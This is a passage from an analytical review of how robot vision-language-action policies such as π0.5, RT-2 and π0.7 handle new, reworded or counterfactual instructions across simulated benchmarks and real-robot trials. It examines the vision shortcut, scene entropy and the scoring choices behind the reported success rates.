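| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that the policy neglects the destination more than any other part of the instruction. However, 12 of the 13 tasks behind the zero result come from the Spatial scenes, where π0.5 also did badly with new objects. It moved the right object in 3 of 160 trials there, compared with 54 of 160 in the Goal scene and 166 of 440 in the Object scenes. The low scores may therefore reflect how rigidly the policy learned the Spatial tasks as much as any difficulty specific to destinations.

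The Goal result is also lower than the training data might suggest. π0.5 had learned ten tasks in the Goal scene and needed the instruction to choose among them, but it did no better with new objects there (33.8%) than in the Object scenes (37.7%), where it had learned one task per scene. Training a policy on tasks that it can tell apart only by their instructions evidently does not guarantee that it can follow new combinations of the same words.

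Hou and Zhao also tested other models, but these comparisons are weaker evidence about language. In their tests, π0 scored 48.3% on the original LIBERO tasks, about half of what Fang and colleagues measured. It was therefore already performing poorly before the tasks changed, which partly explains its 8.6% on the new ones.

### Why one policy has several scores

Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They report that the performance of models scoring above 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes the changed-task setting as redirecting the instruction to another valid object or goal. Zhou and colleagues also mention introducing new sets of objects, which would change more than the words.

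Publications report widely different scores for π0.5 under a changed task. The first LIBERO-PRO row below gives the Harness VLA figures as reprinted in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), and the second gives figures from *HarnessPAI* (2026).

| π0.5 on changed tasks | Spatial scenes | Object scenes | Goal scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | 24.4% | 5.8% | – |
| LangGap | 5.9% | 37.7% | 30.0% |
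| LIBERO-PRO, *Harness VLA* | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO, *HarnessPAI* | 50.6% | 10.8% | 29.0% |

Fang's team and Hou and Zhao both measured at least 97% for π0.5 on the original versions of these suites, so every row shows a large drop. The figures vary too much to give a general rate of instruction following. They vary partly because the tasks differ, as Hou and Zhao's results on individual tasks with a new object ranged from 0% to 80%. Task choice cannot explain why the two LIBERO-PRO rows disagree. The two publications may have built or scored the changed tasks differently, since their results were close (38.0% and 37.6%) when objects in the Goal scene swapped positions and the instruction stayed the same.

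The tests with moved objects suggest that a policy may also fail on new tasks because it can grasp objects only where they were during training. Such a policy would fail to pick up the tomato sauce even if it understood the request, because the sauce is not where the soup was. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* scored 18.1% when objects moved and the instruction stayed familiar, slightly worse than when the task changed. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and that π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. However, *RageVLA* (2026) marked some of LIBERO-PRO's shifted-object trials as impossible for any policy, for example because the object was out of reach or the basket was not on the table.

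*Video Prediction Policy 2* reports much better results for its own policy, which scored between 31% and 58% on changed tasks (100 trials per suite) and between 20% and 58% with moved objects. The best systems therefore no longer typically score near zero on LIBERO-PRO, though they still score far lower than on the original tasks.

### The vision shortcut as a calculation

Fang's and Lian's teams both call this failure a vision shortcut, meaning that the policy chooses its task from the look of the scene. They describe it with Bayes' rule, a formula for combining a prior expectation with new evidence. If o is what the robot sees, l is the instruction and a is an action, then

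P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is the prior, which is how likely the action is in this scene before the robot receives an instruction. The second is the likelihood, which is how well the instruction fits that action. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their sum to give probabilities.

Suppose the robot has learned to pick up the soup in a certain scene, and a user asks for the tomato sauce. The prior is 0.95 for the soup and 0.05 for the sauce. The policy connects the new words to the right object fairly well, so the likelihood is 0.1 for the soup and 0.9 for the sauce.

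- Soup: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
- Sauce: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

The robot picks up the soup with probability 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%, even though the instruction fits the sauce nine times better. The prior favours the soup by 19 to 1, so the instruction would have to fit the sauce more than 19 times better to win. Other values lead to different outcomes:

| Prior for the soup | Likelihood for soup and sauce | Probability of picking up the soup |
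|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 10% |

A policy can therefore fail because its prior is too strong or because it has learned too little about what the words mean, and in either case the robot picks up the soup. Fang and colleagues' records of π0.5's grasps suggest that the words had some effect. The grasps clustered around the trained object with the trained instruction and still centred on it with no instruction, but with a new instruction they were spread around both the trained object and the requested one. Fang and colleagues' remedy, action guidance, amplifies the difference the instruction makes to the predicted action, so it only works if the words have some effect already.

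The formula is only a way of thinking about the policy, since the network doesn't compute the two factors separately and nobody has measured them for these models. But it does make sense of an experiment in which Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with some of the instructions randomly deleted. The deletions train the policy to act on the scene alone, even though they also make blank instructions familiar and so might seem to allow a fairer test. On CF-Spatial, success at the new task fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the share of trials in which the policy performed the old task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%.

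Lian and colleagues explain how training produces the shortcut using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the information that actions carry about the instruction when the scene v is already known:

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If each scene appears with only one instruction, H(l | v) is zero, and so is the mutual information. In the Goal scene, with ten equally common tasks, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Lian and colleagues infer that ordinary imitation learning cannot make a policy depend on language when this uncertainty is zero, and their LangForce system adds a training objective to create that dependence. However, the bound applies to the training data. When it is zero, a policy can fit the data without using the words, but a pretrained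 model may already connect words with actions, and fine-tuning may not erase all of those connections.

### The effect of fine-tuning

Almost all of these results come from models fine-tuned on a small simulated dataset. Hou and Zhao's copy of the official LIBERO data contains roughly 1,700 demonstrations for 40 tasks, most of them in scenes with a single task. The tests measure how well a model can still follow instructions after this training, and a policy trained on a wider range of tasks might keep more of that ability.

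The shortcut also appears outside simulation. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with three identical white cups, using 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the others. When asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials, and when asked for the right cup, it did so in seven of ten. It picked up the middle cup every time it tried, so poor grasping does not explain the errors.

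Hou and Zhao tried to correct the imbalance with new demonstrations. For a single new task, 56 demonstrations raised success from 3.75% to 90%. This shows that the arm could learn the movement, but a policy can do this well on one task by memorising it. They then trained a policy on five new tasks and one original task, and success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they included all 40 original tasks, success on the new tasks reached only 4%. The original demonstrations may have restored the association between each scene and its old task. But both policies trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on all 40 original tasks also had far less practice on each new task, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

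## Benchmarks built to require understanding of the instruction

In most LIBERO training scenes, a policy can infer the task from the image alone, so one that fails on a new instruction may never have needed the instructions it was trained with. Some newer benchmarks pair each training scene with several tasks, so the image alone doesn't determine the task. If reliance on the image were the only reason policies fail on new instructions, policies trained on these scenes should handle new instructions well.

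*InstructMove* (2026) calls a test "text-indispensable" when the scene allows several plausible actions but only one fits the instruction. The real-robot tasks in *JEPA-WAM*, which all use the same box, plate and towel basket, follow the same principle. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 75 simulated tasks and tests nine policies on them.

### Scene entropy

Guo and colleagues measure how far a scene gives its task away with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known:

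H_scene = − Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. Rewording an instruction does not create a new task, so paraphrases leave the entropy unchanged. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula simplifies to

H_scene = Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks in scene s and K is the total. RoboFollow has six starting scenes with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks:

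- The four scenes with 16 tasks contribute 64/75 × 4 = 3.413 bits.
- The scene with 7 tasks contributes 7/75 × 2.807 = 0.262 bits.
- The scene with 4 tasks contributes 4/75 × 2 = 0.107 bits.

The total is 3.78 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among fourteen equally likely tasks. LIBERO averages 0.88 bits, but its suites range from 0 for Spatial and Object to 0.20 for Long and 3.32 for Goal. Only Goal comes close to RoboFollow, which goes beyond it mainly by having more tasks and in how it tests them.

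Scene entropy describes the training data, and a policy may rely on its instruction even where the entropy is zero. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested this by giving policies the instruction for a different task from the same LIBERO suite and counting how often they completed the scene's original task anyway. From this they calculated the share of a policy's success that depends on the instruction:

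language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's share was 2% on Object and 100% on Goal, as the entropies would suggest. But the older OpenVLA had a share of at least 97% on every suite, including the two with zero entropy. A policy can therefore take the shortcut when the scene alone identifies the task, but does not always do so. The share is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also make a policy fail at a task it would have completed with no instruction.

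### What RoboFollow varies

RoboFollow has four families of tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. For each family, the table gives an example of a trained phrase and how the test changes it.

| Family | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | "the block to the right of the red ball" | "the block to the left of the red cylinder" |
| Object properties | "rightmost cube" | "red cube" |
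| Routes and orientation | "avoid passing over the red slab" | "pass over the green slab" |
| Logic | "if A then do B else do C" | The same form with another condition |

Each family has four test levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but changes the scene, usually by swapping objects. L2 keeps the trained layout but recombines familiar words into a new instruction, as in the table. L3 changes both.

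The training data includes the movements required at every level. In the spatial example for L2, both phrases refer to the same block, which the robot has already learned to pick up. L2 is therefore close to a paraphrase test, but the policy has learned up to sixteen movements for each scene, so it cannot pass by always repeating the same one.

Guo and colleagues divide each task into up to three stages and give each stage an intent score and an execution score. Intent measures whether the robot chose the right object, route or branch of a condition, and execution measures whether it completed the step. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it earns credit for intent but not for execution. A fifth of the score is for finishing properly, which includes not starting another task. A separate completion rate measures how often the robot completes the whole task.

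### Results for nine policies

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on 3,750 demonstrations, 50 per task. These are the intent scores for the first two families, in per cent. The last row shows π0.5 with a blank instruction.

| Policy | Spatial L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Properties L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
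| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 96.4 | 76.3 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 | 82.5 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 46.4 | 77.1 | 7.0 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| X-VLA | 76.7 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 45.7 | 76.7 | 6.8 | 38.7 | 16.3 |
| Motus | 73.4 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 78.2 | 53.1 | 17.9 | 16.2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 70.9 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
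| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 23.3 | 10.2 | 18.9 |
| π0.5, blank | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT barely learned the training tasks, so its low scores at the other levels are weak evidence of how it handles new instructions. The other eight models learned the training tasks but still did much worse at almost every other level.

With blank instructions, π0.5's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 6.3% on trained spatial tasks and from 100% to 9.4% on trained property tasks. This confirms that the scenes do not reveal the task.

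Six policies scored zero on spatial relations after a swap. A robot that chose blocks at random would sometimes be right, so these policies had probably learned to associate each instruction with a fixed place on the table. The training instructions make this easy because they always describe the block to pick up as to the right of the red ball, to the left of the green ball or in front of the red cylinder. A policy can tell the three descriptions apart by the relation alone, without learning that the position of the ball or cylinder matters.

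This may also explain why eight of the nine policies did better on spatial relations at L3 than at L1. In one L3 example, the new instruction refers to the block to the right of the green ball. If the green ball is where the red one was, a policy can succeed by going to the place it learned for "right". High scene entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but only to distinguish between the trained tasks, as in LIBERO's Goal suite.

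On object properties, new descriptions lowered π0.5's completion rate more than swaps did. The rate fell from 100% on trained tasks to 68.8% after a swap and 20.6% when the descriptions combined familiar attributes in new ways. With a blank instruction, π0.5 completed 11.2% of the same recombined tasks, so the new descriptions helped only modestly.

The drops were also large in the other two families. π0.5's intent score on logic fell from 84.1% to 34.0% when the scene changed, for example when someone had emptied a bowl and the robot had to follow the "else" branch. On routes and orientation, its completion rate fell from 81.3% to zero when the instructions were reworded, and no policy completed more than 2% of the reworded tasks. The rewording itself may partly explain why every policy did so badly. "Avoid passing over the red slab" means "pass over the green slab" only if the robot knows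 that there are just two routes. The test also changes "long side facing right" to "short side facing front".

Averaged over all families and levels, π0.5 scored 55.7% on intent and 53.0% on execution, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong thing to do rather than from clumsy execution.

### Possible causes

Guo and colleagues asked π0.5's vision-language model twenty questions about the property scene, such as the colour of the leftmost bowl. It answered two correctly before fine-tuning and three after, while the original model on which π0.5 builds answered one. Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, answered 19, but a policy built on it also failed on new instructions. The low scores may partly reflect trouble with the question format, because π0.5 distinguished the objects well enough to score 77.5% for intent after the objects changed places.

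More training data of the same kind helped only a little. In a separate experiment on the sixteen property tasks, increasing the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's intent score on recombined descriptions from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five phrasings of each training instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but barely changed the L2 score.

The training layouts were nearly fixed, with each object moving by only one or two centimetres between demonstrations, so little in the data would teach a policy to distinguish the red ball from its position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try more varied layouts, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from this narrow fine-tuning. They kept the objects simple and the tasks short so that physical difficulty would not obscure the results.

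### Rewording the instruction

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, isolated the effect of wording. They started from LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task, and had a language model write 4,092 paraphrases of its ten instructions. The paraphrases cover 43 combinations of changes to the object's name and to the way of requesting the action. The scene and the task stay the same. These are the success rates for five models, two of them in two versions:

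| Policy | Original wording | Paraphrases | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language model frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

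Changing the object's name lowered success rates the most. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the paraphrase kept the name and 41.7% when it used a synonym, such as "range" for "stove". The training instructions use only one name for each object, so fine-tuning does not teach the policy any others. Training on all four suites, which together have four times as many tasks, did not improve OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with synonyms.

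Indirect requests also lowered success. The policies averaged 82.7% success when the paraphrase left the request for the action unchanged and about 48% when it turned the request into a question or a hint. It is debatable whether some of these paraphrases are instructions, since a person who asks "Is the stove heating up?" may only want an answer. Fifteen people checked 205 of the paraphrases, and a majority accepted all but one as equivalent to the original. Most of the doubts, however, concerned indirect requests.

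A plain success rate gives easy and difficult paraphrases equal weight. Kim and colleagues therefore also weight each success by the distance between the paraphrase and the original:

d = 1 − ½(S_K + S_T)

S_K measures how similar the important words are, and S_T measures how similar the grammar is. VLA-Adapter's score falls from 46.3% to 36.1% with this weighting, so its successes came disproportionately from easier paraphrases. π0.5's score falls less, from 71.4% to 65.4%.

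To see whether the robots misunderstood the instruction or failed to carry it out, Kim and colleagues compared the arm's path in each failed trial with its average path in successful trials of the same task. They counted a failure as a planning failure if the path strayed further from the average than any successful one had. By this measure, planning failures made up 79.5% to 95.5% of failures, depending on the policy. This shows that the arm went somewhere else, but not whether it was attempting another task or just wandering.

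Li and colleagues' paraphrases keep every reference to an object, so their test is a useful check on the role of object names. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on Goal in their test. That is about a third of its loss in *LIBERO-Para*, and close to the eight or so points it lost in *LIBERO-Para* when the names stayed the same. π0.5 lost 7.2 points in Li and colleagues' test.

The older OpenVLA was far more sensitive, even to paraphrases that kept the names. On the Spatial suite it lost 14.8 points with synonyms for other words, 28.8 with typos and odd capitalisation, and 48.0 with restructured sentences. So the most harmful kind of rewording depends on the policy as well as on the paraphrases.

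Across three policies and four suites, Li and colleagues found a clear loss from paraphrasing only where the language share was high. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, had a clear loss only on Goal, which fits Fei and colleagues' suspicion about why it seemed robust to rewording. Li and colleagues' paraphrases were less reliable than those in *LIBERO-Para*, since one author judged that 78 of the 240 changed the task. Excluding those 78 left every measured loss within its original margin of error.

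Coping with new wording is also a different ability from coping with visual changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores from 51.2% to 82.2% on *LIBERO-Para*, though the highest is provisional. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes are visual, came fourth on the paraphrases.

### Instructions about how to act

A robot may choose the right task and still ignore an instruction about how to do it, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* They ran five public vision-language-action models on simulated tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, and collected 684 failures. For each failure, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction to give the robot, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50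 corrections and judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure.

They then repeated each failed trial from the same starting position in several ways:

| What changed | Trials that now succeeded |
|---|---|
| A new random seed, with no added text | 20.9% |
| A neutral sentence after the instruction | 19.7% |
| The correction after the instruction | 10.2% |
| The correction with its advice reversed | 8.2% |

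Correct advice was hardly better than reversed advice, and both were worse than none. Adding a neutral sentence did almost no harm, so the extra length of the instruction does not explain this. Using a new random seed with the corrections also made little difference. The advice evidently affected the movements, but usually not in the way it should have.

Advice during the task was no more useful. When a second vision-language model watched the robot and offered a correction only after noticing a failure, the success rate barely changed. When it described the next movement at every check, the success rate fell by 12.9 points for the three general models and by 17.0 points for the two designed to follow instructions better. This test is weaker evidence than the repeated trials because some of the advice may have been wrong.

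Park and colleagues suspected that the problem was in the training data, where one sentence normally describes a whole demonstration, even though the robot reaches, grasps and lifts during it. They kept the demonstrations and used a language model to add descriptions of the movement in each part, for a total of 272,662 sentences. They then trained each of the five models with these descriptions, along with a comparison version without them.

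When a correction and its reverse specified opposite directions, the models trained with the descriptions moved further in the requested direction in 84.4% of cases. The comparison models did so in 52.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Both sets of models were trained on the same demonstrations, so this is good evidence that the text in the training data limited what the models could follow. Training with the descriptions still did not make corrections reliably useful, because corrections turned fewer failed trials into successes (12.1%) than a new random seed did (14.4%).

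A robot can often complete these tasks without following the advice. Park and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called SIMPLER-IN, in which only the instruction contains a condition that the robot must meet:

- In Path, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open.
- In Grasp, the robot must take the carrot by its green end or its orange end.
- In Place, the robot must put a spoon on the far half or the near half of a towel.

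Each model had 24 trials per task. The table pools the five models in each group and shows how often the robot followed the condition in trials where it completed the basic task.

| Models | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions | 0% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Trained without the added descriptions | 0% | 46.7% | 46.4% |
| Trained with the added descriptions | 0% | 35.3% | 44.4% |

Grasp and Place each have two equally common conditions, so a policy that ignored the instruction would score about 50%. On Path, such a policy would score zero, because the barrier stands between the carrot and the plate, and a robot that takes its usual direct route always crosses it. The models' score of zero on Path therefore doesn't show that they did the opposite of what the instruction said.

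The models that had learned to follow directions did no better on these tasks. Most of the added descriptions were about the direction of movement, and few mentioned part of an object or which side to approach it from. The results suggest that learning to follow one kind of advice does not teach a policy to follow others, though they all come from short tasks on one simulated robot.

### Where the benchmarks agree

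The tests differ in what they make new for the policy:

| Test | Instruction | Scene | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFollow L1 | Familiar | Changed | Learned with another instruction |
| RoboFollow L2 | Familiar words in new combinations | Familiar | Learned |
| *LIBERO-Para* | New wording, often with new object names | Familiar | Learned |
| SIMPLER-IN | Familiar task with an added condition | Slightly altered | Sometimes new |

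None of these benchmarks tests how policies handle a wholly new skill, such as folding. The first three use movements the policies have already learned, and in all three the robot fails mostly by going to the wrong place rather than by dropping things. This agreement is fairly strong evidence that a policy can learn a movement and still fail to select it from a new description.

Estimates of how much a new description hurts performance differ between benchmarks. π0.5 kept about three-quarters of its success on *LIBERO-Para* but only about a fifth of its completion rate when descriptions recombined object properties. Synonyms can make a request unfamiliar, but they seldom make it resemble a different trained task. A recombined description can share words with the trained descriptions of several objects, so a policy that matches keywords may choose the wrong one. This explanation remains unproven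 because the policies also had different training data in the two tests.

RoboFollow's route tasks help to interpret the zero scores on SIMPLER-IN's instructions about manner. π0.5 completed 81.3% of the route tasks when the instructions used the wording from training, so a vision-language-action model can follow an instruction about its path if the training data pair that instruction with the right movement. When the instructions described the same paths in different words, π0.5 completed none of the tasks.

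## Real-robot trials with new instructions

Most of the policies in the simulated tests learned from a few thousand demonstrations in a handful of scenes just before the test. Developers who test their own models on physical robots use much broader training data, and they report far more success with new instructions. However, they have meant different things by "new", and as datasets have grown, it has become harder to tell whether they already contain a test instruction.

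### RT-1 and new pairings

RT-1's annotated task set was a list of 744 instructions, so Brohan and colleagues knew exactly which instructions were new. They chose 21 that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. A robot that had never practised "pick up the apple", for example, had handled apples under other instructions. They also trained three other policies on the same data, using the designs of BC-Z and of Gato, an earlier general-purpose model:

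| Policy | More than 200 trained instructions | 21 new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97% | 76% |
| Gato | 65% | 52% |
| BC-Z, larger version | 56% | 43% |
| BC-Z | 72% | 19% |

The RT-1 project ran more than 3,000 real trials, but the scores for new instructions seem to come from very few of them. All four scores match a whole number of successes out of 21 (16, 11, 9 and 4), as they would if each policy attempted each of 21 instructions once. In that case, RT-1's true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%, and its lead over Gato could be due to chance. BC-Z's fall from 72% on trained instructions to 19% on new ones is too large to be due to chance. BC-Z was trained on the same instructions and recordings as RT-1, so success on trained instructions is a poor guide to success on new ones.

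Another of their experiments suggests that a new pairing is much harder when the robot has little experience of the object. Brohan and colleagues added simulated recordings of objects that the real robot had never handled, then tested the real robot on picking up and moving objects:

| Training data | Trained instructions, real objects | Instructions practised only in simulation | New pairings with the simulated objects |
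|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 92% | 23% | 7% |
| Real and simulated recordings | 90% | 87% | 33% |

Without the simulated recordings, the objects in the last two columns were new to the policy. With the recordings, the policy usually succeeded in picking up a real object that it had practised picking up in simulation. But it usually failed to move that object next to an apple, a movement it had practised only with other objects. The change from simulation to reality probably explains little of this gap, since it hardly affected performance on the instructions practised in simulation. RT-1 did much better on the 21 held-out instructions, which were also new pairings of movement and object, presumably because it knew those objects from real recordings.

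RT-1 also became less reliable as its surroundings grew less familiar. In a real office kitchen, it succeeded 88% of the time when only the counter layout and lighting were new. The rate fell to 50% when the kitchen also contained unfamiliar distracting objects and the tasks involved new settings, new objects or unusual locations, such as near a sink.

### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

RT-2 was trained on the same robot recordings as RT-1, mixed with the web images and text already used to train its vision-language model. *RT-2* (2023) reports about 6,000 trials. One set covered more than 280 tasks, mostly picking and placing, in which the objects, the background or the room was new. RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 on these tasks, although the two did about equally well on instructions they had been trained on.

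Another set of instructions required knowledge missing from the robot data. They included "move apple to 3", "move the coke can to the person with glasses" and a request in Spanish. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. RT-1 must therefore have succeeded in fewer than a third of the trials, and RT-2 could still have failed often.

The experimenters compared the policies by running them one after another in the same conditions, and all of them had learned from the same robot data. RT-2 was far larger than RT-1, but size alone does not explain its lead, because a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2 performed very poorly when trained from scratch.

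These instructions used new words but required only movements the robot already knew. RT-2's developers did not expect web data to teach the robot new movements, and they list this as a limitation. In RT-1's set, 337 of the 744 instructions were to move one object near another. To move an apple to the number 3, RT-2 therefore had to recognise the 3 and make one of the movements it had practised most.

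An experimental version of RT-2 generated a short plan before acting. When asked for a drink, it generated "pick 7up can" and then reached for the can. The plan turned an unfamiliar request into the kind of instruction RT-2 had been trained on. The RT-2 paper gives examples of this behaviour but no success rates.

### Larger datasets and unfamiliar homes

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a similar open-source model with seven billion parameters. The model was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, more than seven times as many as RT-1, from Open X-Embodiment, a collection covering many kinds of robot. Many other groups have tested it, partly because it is openly available. Pooling data makes it harder to hold out an instruction, because even after one sentence is removed, another laboratory's recordings may show the same task under a different label.

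In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, announced that its model π0.5 could control a mobile robot to clean up a new kitchen or bedroom. This is a demanding test of vision and movement, since the robot cannot repeat a memorised path in a room it has never seen. But the instruction to clean a kitchen can be familiar even in a new kitchen, so success does not show that the model can follow new instructions.

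### The prompt for π0.7

The company introduced π0.7 a year later. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report strong signs of compositional generalisation, and say that earlier vision-language-action models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data. The model has about five billion parameters. Its main novelty is the prompt, C_t, which replaces the single instruction ℓ that π0.5 received:

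a_{t:t+H} = π_θ(o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

As before, the output is a short sequence of actions. The observations o now include several seconds of history as well as the current camera images. The prompt can have five parts, which training sometimes leaves out:

| Part | Example | How often training omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | – |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | In 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
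| Subgoal images | The scene as it should look shortly, from up to three cameras | In 75% of examples |
| Episode metadata | 8,000 steps long, quality 5 out of 5, no mistake | All of it in 15% of examples, and each item separately in 5% |
| Control mode | Commands for the joints or for the gripper's position | Never |

The metadata allow the model to learn from bad recordings, including failed demonstrations and trials of older models. A policy trained on good and bad recordings tends to average them if they aren't labelled. With the metadata, it can learn what a mistake looks like, and the prompt can then specify the highest quality, no mistakes and a fast pace. To test this, Ai and colleagues trained models to fold laundry, using increasingly large and mixed sets of recordings. Models with metadata kept improving as the sets grew, while those without could get worse.

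Randomly omitting parts of the prompt during training prepares the model for incomplete prompts. Subgoal images have to be omitted often because they make training too easy. When an image shows where the arm will be in a few seconds, the model only has to work out the movement between two images. If every example included a subgoal image, the model could do well in training while learning little about what the words mean, which would be another vision shortcut.

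During a task, either a person or a second language-driven policy supplies the subtask. A 14-billion-parameter image generator produces the subgoal images and replaces them whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. This setup resembles SuSIE, except that π0.7 also receives the subtask in words and can run without the images.

### New rooms, unusual descriptions and reversed tasks

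Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each scenario was a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. The rooms were cluttered enough to allow many different tasks, so the robot was less likely to succeed if it ignored the instructions. π0.7 followed a much higher percentage of instructions correctly than π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6. However, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are so broad that they cannot easily say how new the instructions were.

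One test compared π0.7 with older models on standard instructions and on complex, deliberately unusual ones. The standard instructions resembled those in training, such as "pick up the spoon". The complex ones described objects indirectly, asking for "the object I would use to eat soup" or for whichever fruit lay on the biggest plate. All the models did well on the standard instructions, so they could handle the basic movements. On the complex ones, π0.7 did significantly better than the older models, and adding generated subgoal images improved its performance further. As with RT-2, the difficulty was mainly in recognising what the words referred to.

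Two other tests reversed habits from the training data, much as counterfactual instructions do in simulation. In one, the training data showed robots clearing a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The test robot had to put seven dishes or utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, with one point for each item. A robot that ignored the instruction and sorted as usual would score zero. π0.7 clearly outperformed the older models, which is good evidence that instructions can override a trained habit in π0.7.

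The other reversed task was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings showed only the opposite. Its score is harder to interpret because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which a robot could do without moving the plate. Generated subgoal images were critical to success on this task. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the image generator's training on web data, which taught it to turn such an instruction into a picture. The policy may have overcome the habit learned from the recordings mainly because of the picture, so this task is weaker evidence that the policy itself followed the words.

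According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of trials on familiar tasks and in 60% to 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. Even a score of 80% may be close to what the hardware allows. They tested one such combination, folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the robot's folding data came from other robots. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of their own attempts by remote control. (The human figure is slightly odd, because 24 successes in the reported 30 trials would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.)

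### Coaching a robot through a task

The best-known test of π0.7 was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. When the robot received the whole task as one instruction, it completed only part of it after a few false starts, according to *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement accompanying the paper. It did much better when a person told it each step in turn, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato".

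Ai and colleagues call this language coaching. They also used it to get the robot to empty an air fryer and toast a bagel. Older models did very poorly with coaching, so step-by-step instructions work only if the policy can follow each one.

However, the person coaching the robot does part of its job. They choose the steps, decide when to begin the next one, and can respond to what the robot has just done. The robot only has to follow short instructions that combine a familiar movement with an unfamiliar object or appliance. Coached success is therefore evidence that π0.7 can follow short new instructions. The attempt without coaching, which failed, is the better test of whether it can carry out a long new task. Xu and Wu found a similar difference in simulation, where policies were more reliable when given explicit commands one at a time.

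The scoring makes partial success look better than it might to a user. Loading the air fryer is worth four points, one each for opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the door. A robot that did everything except put the sweet potato in would score 75%, even though it left the air fryer empty.

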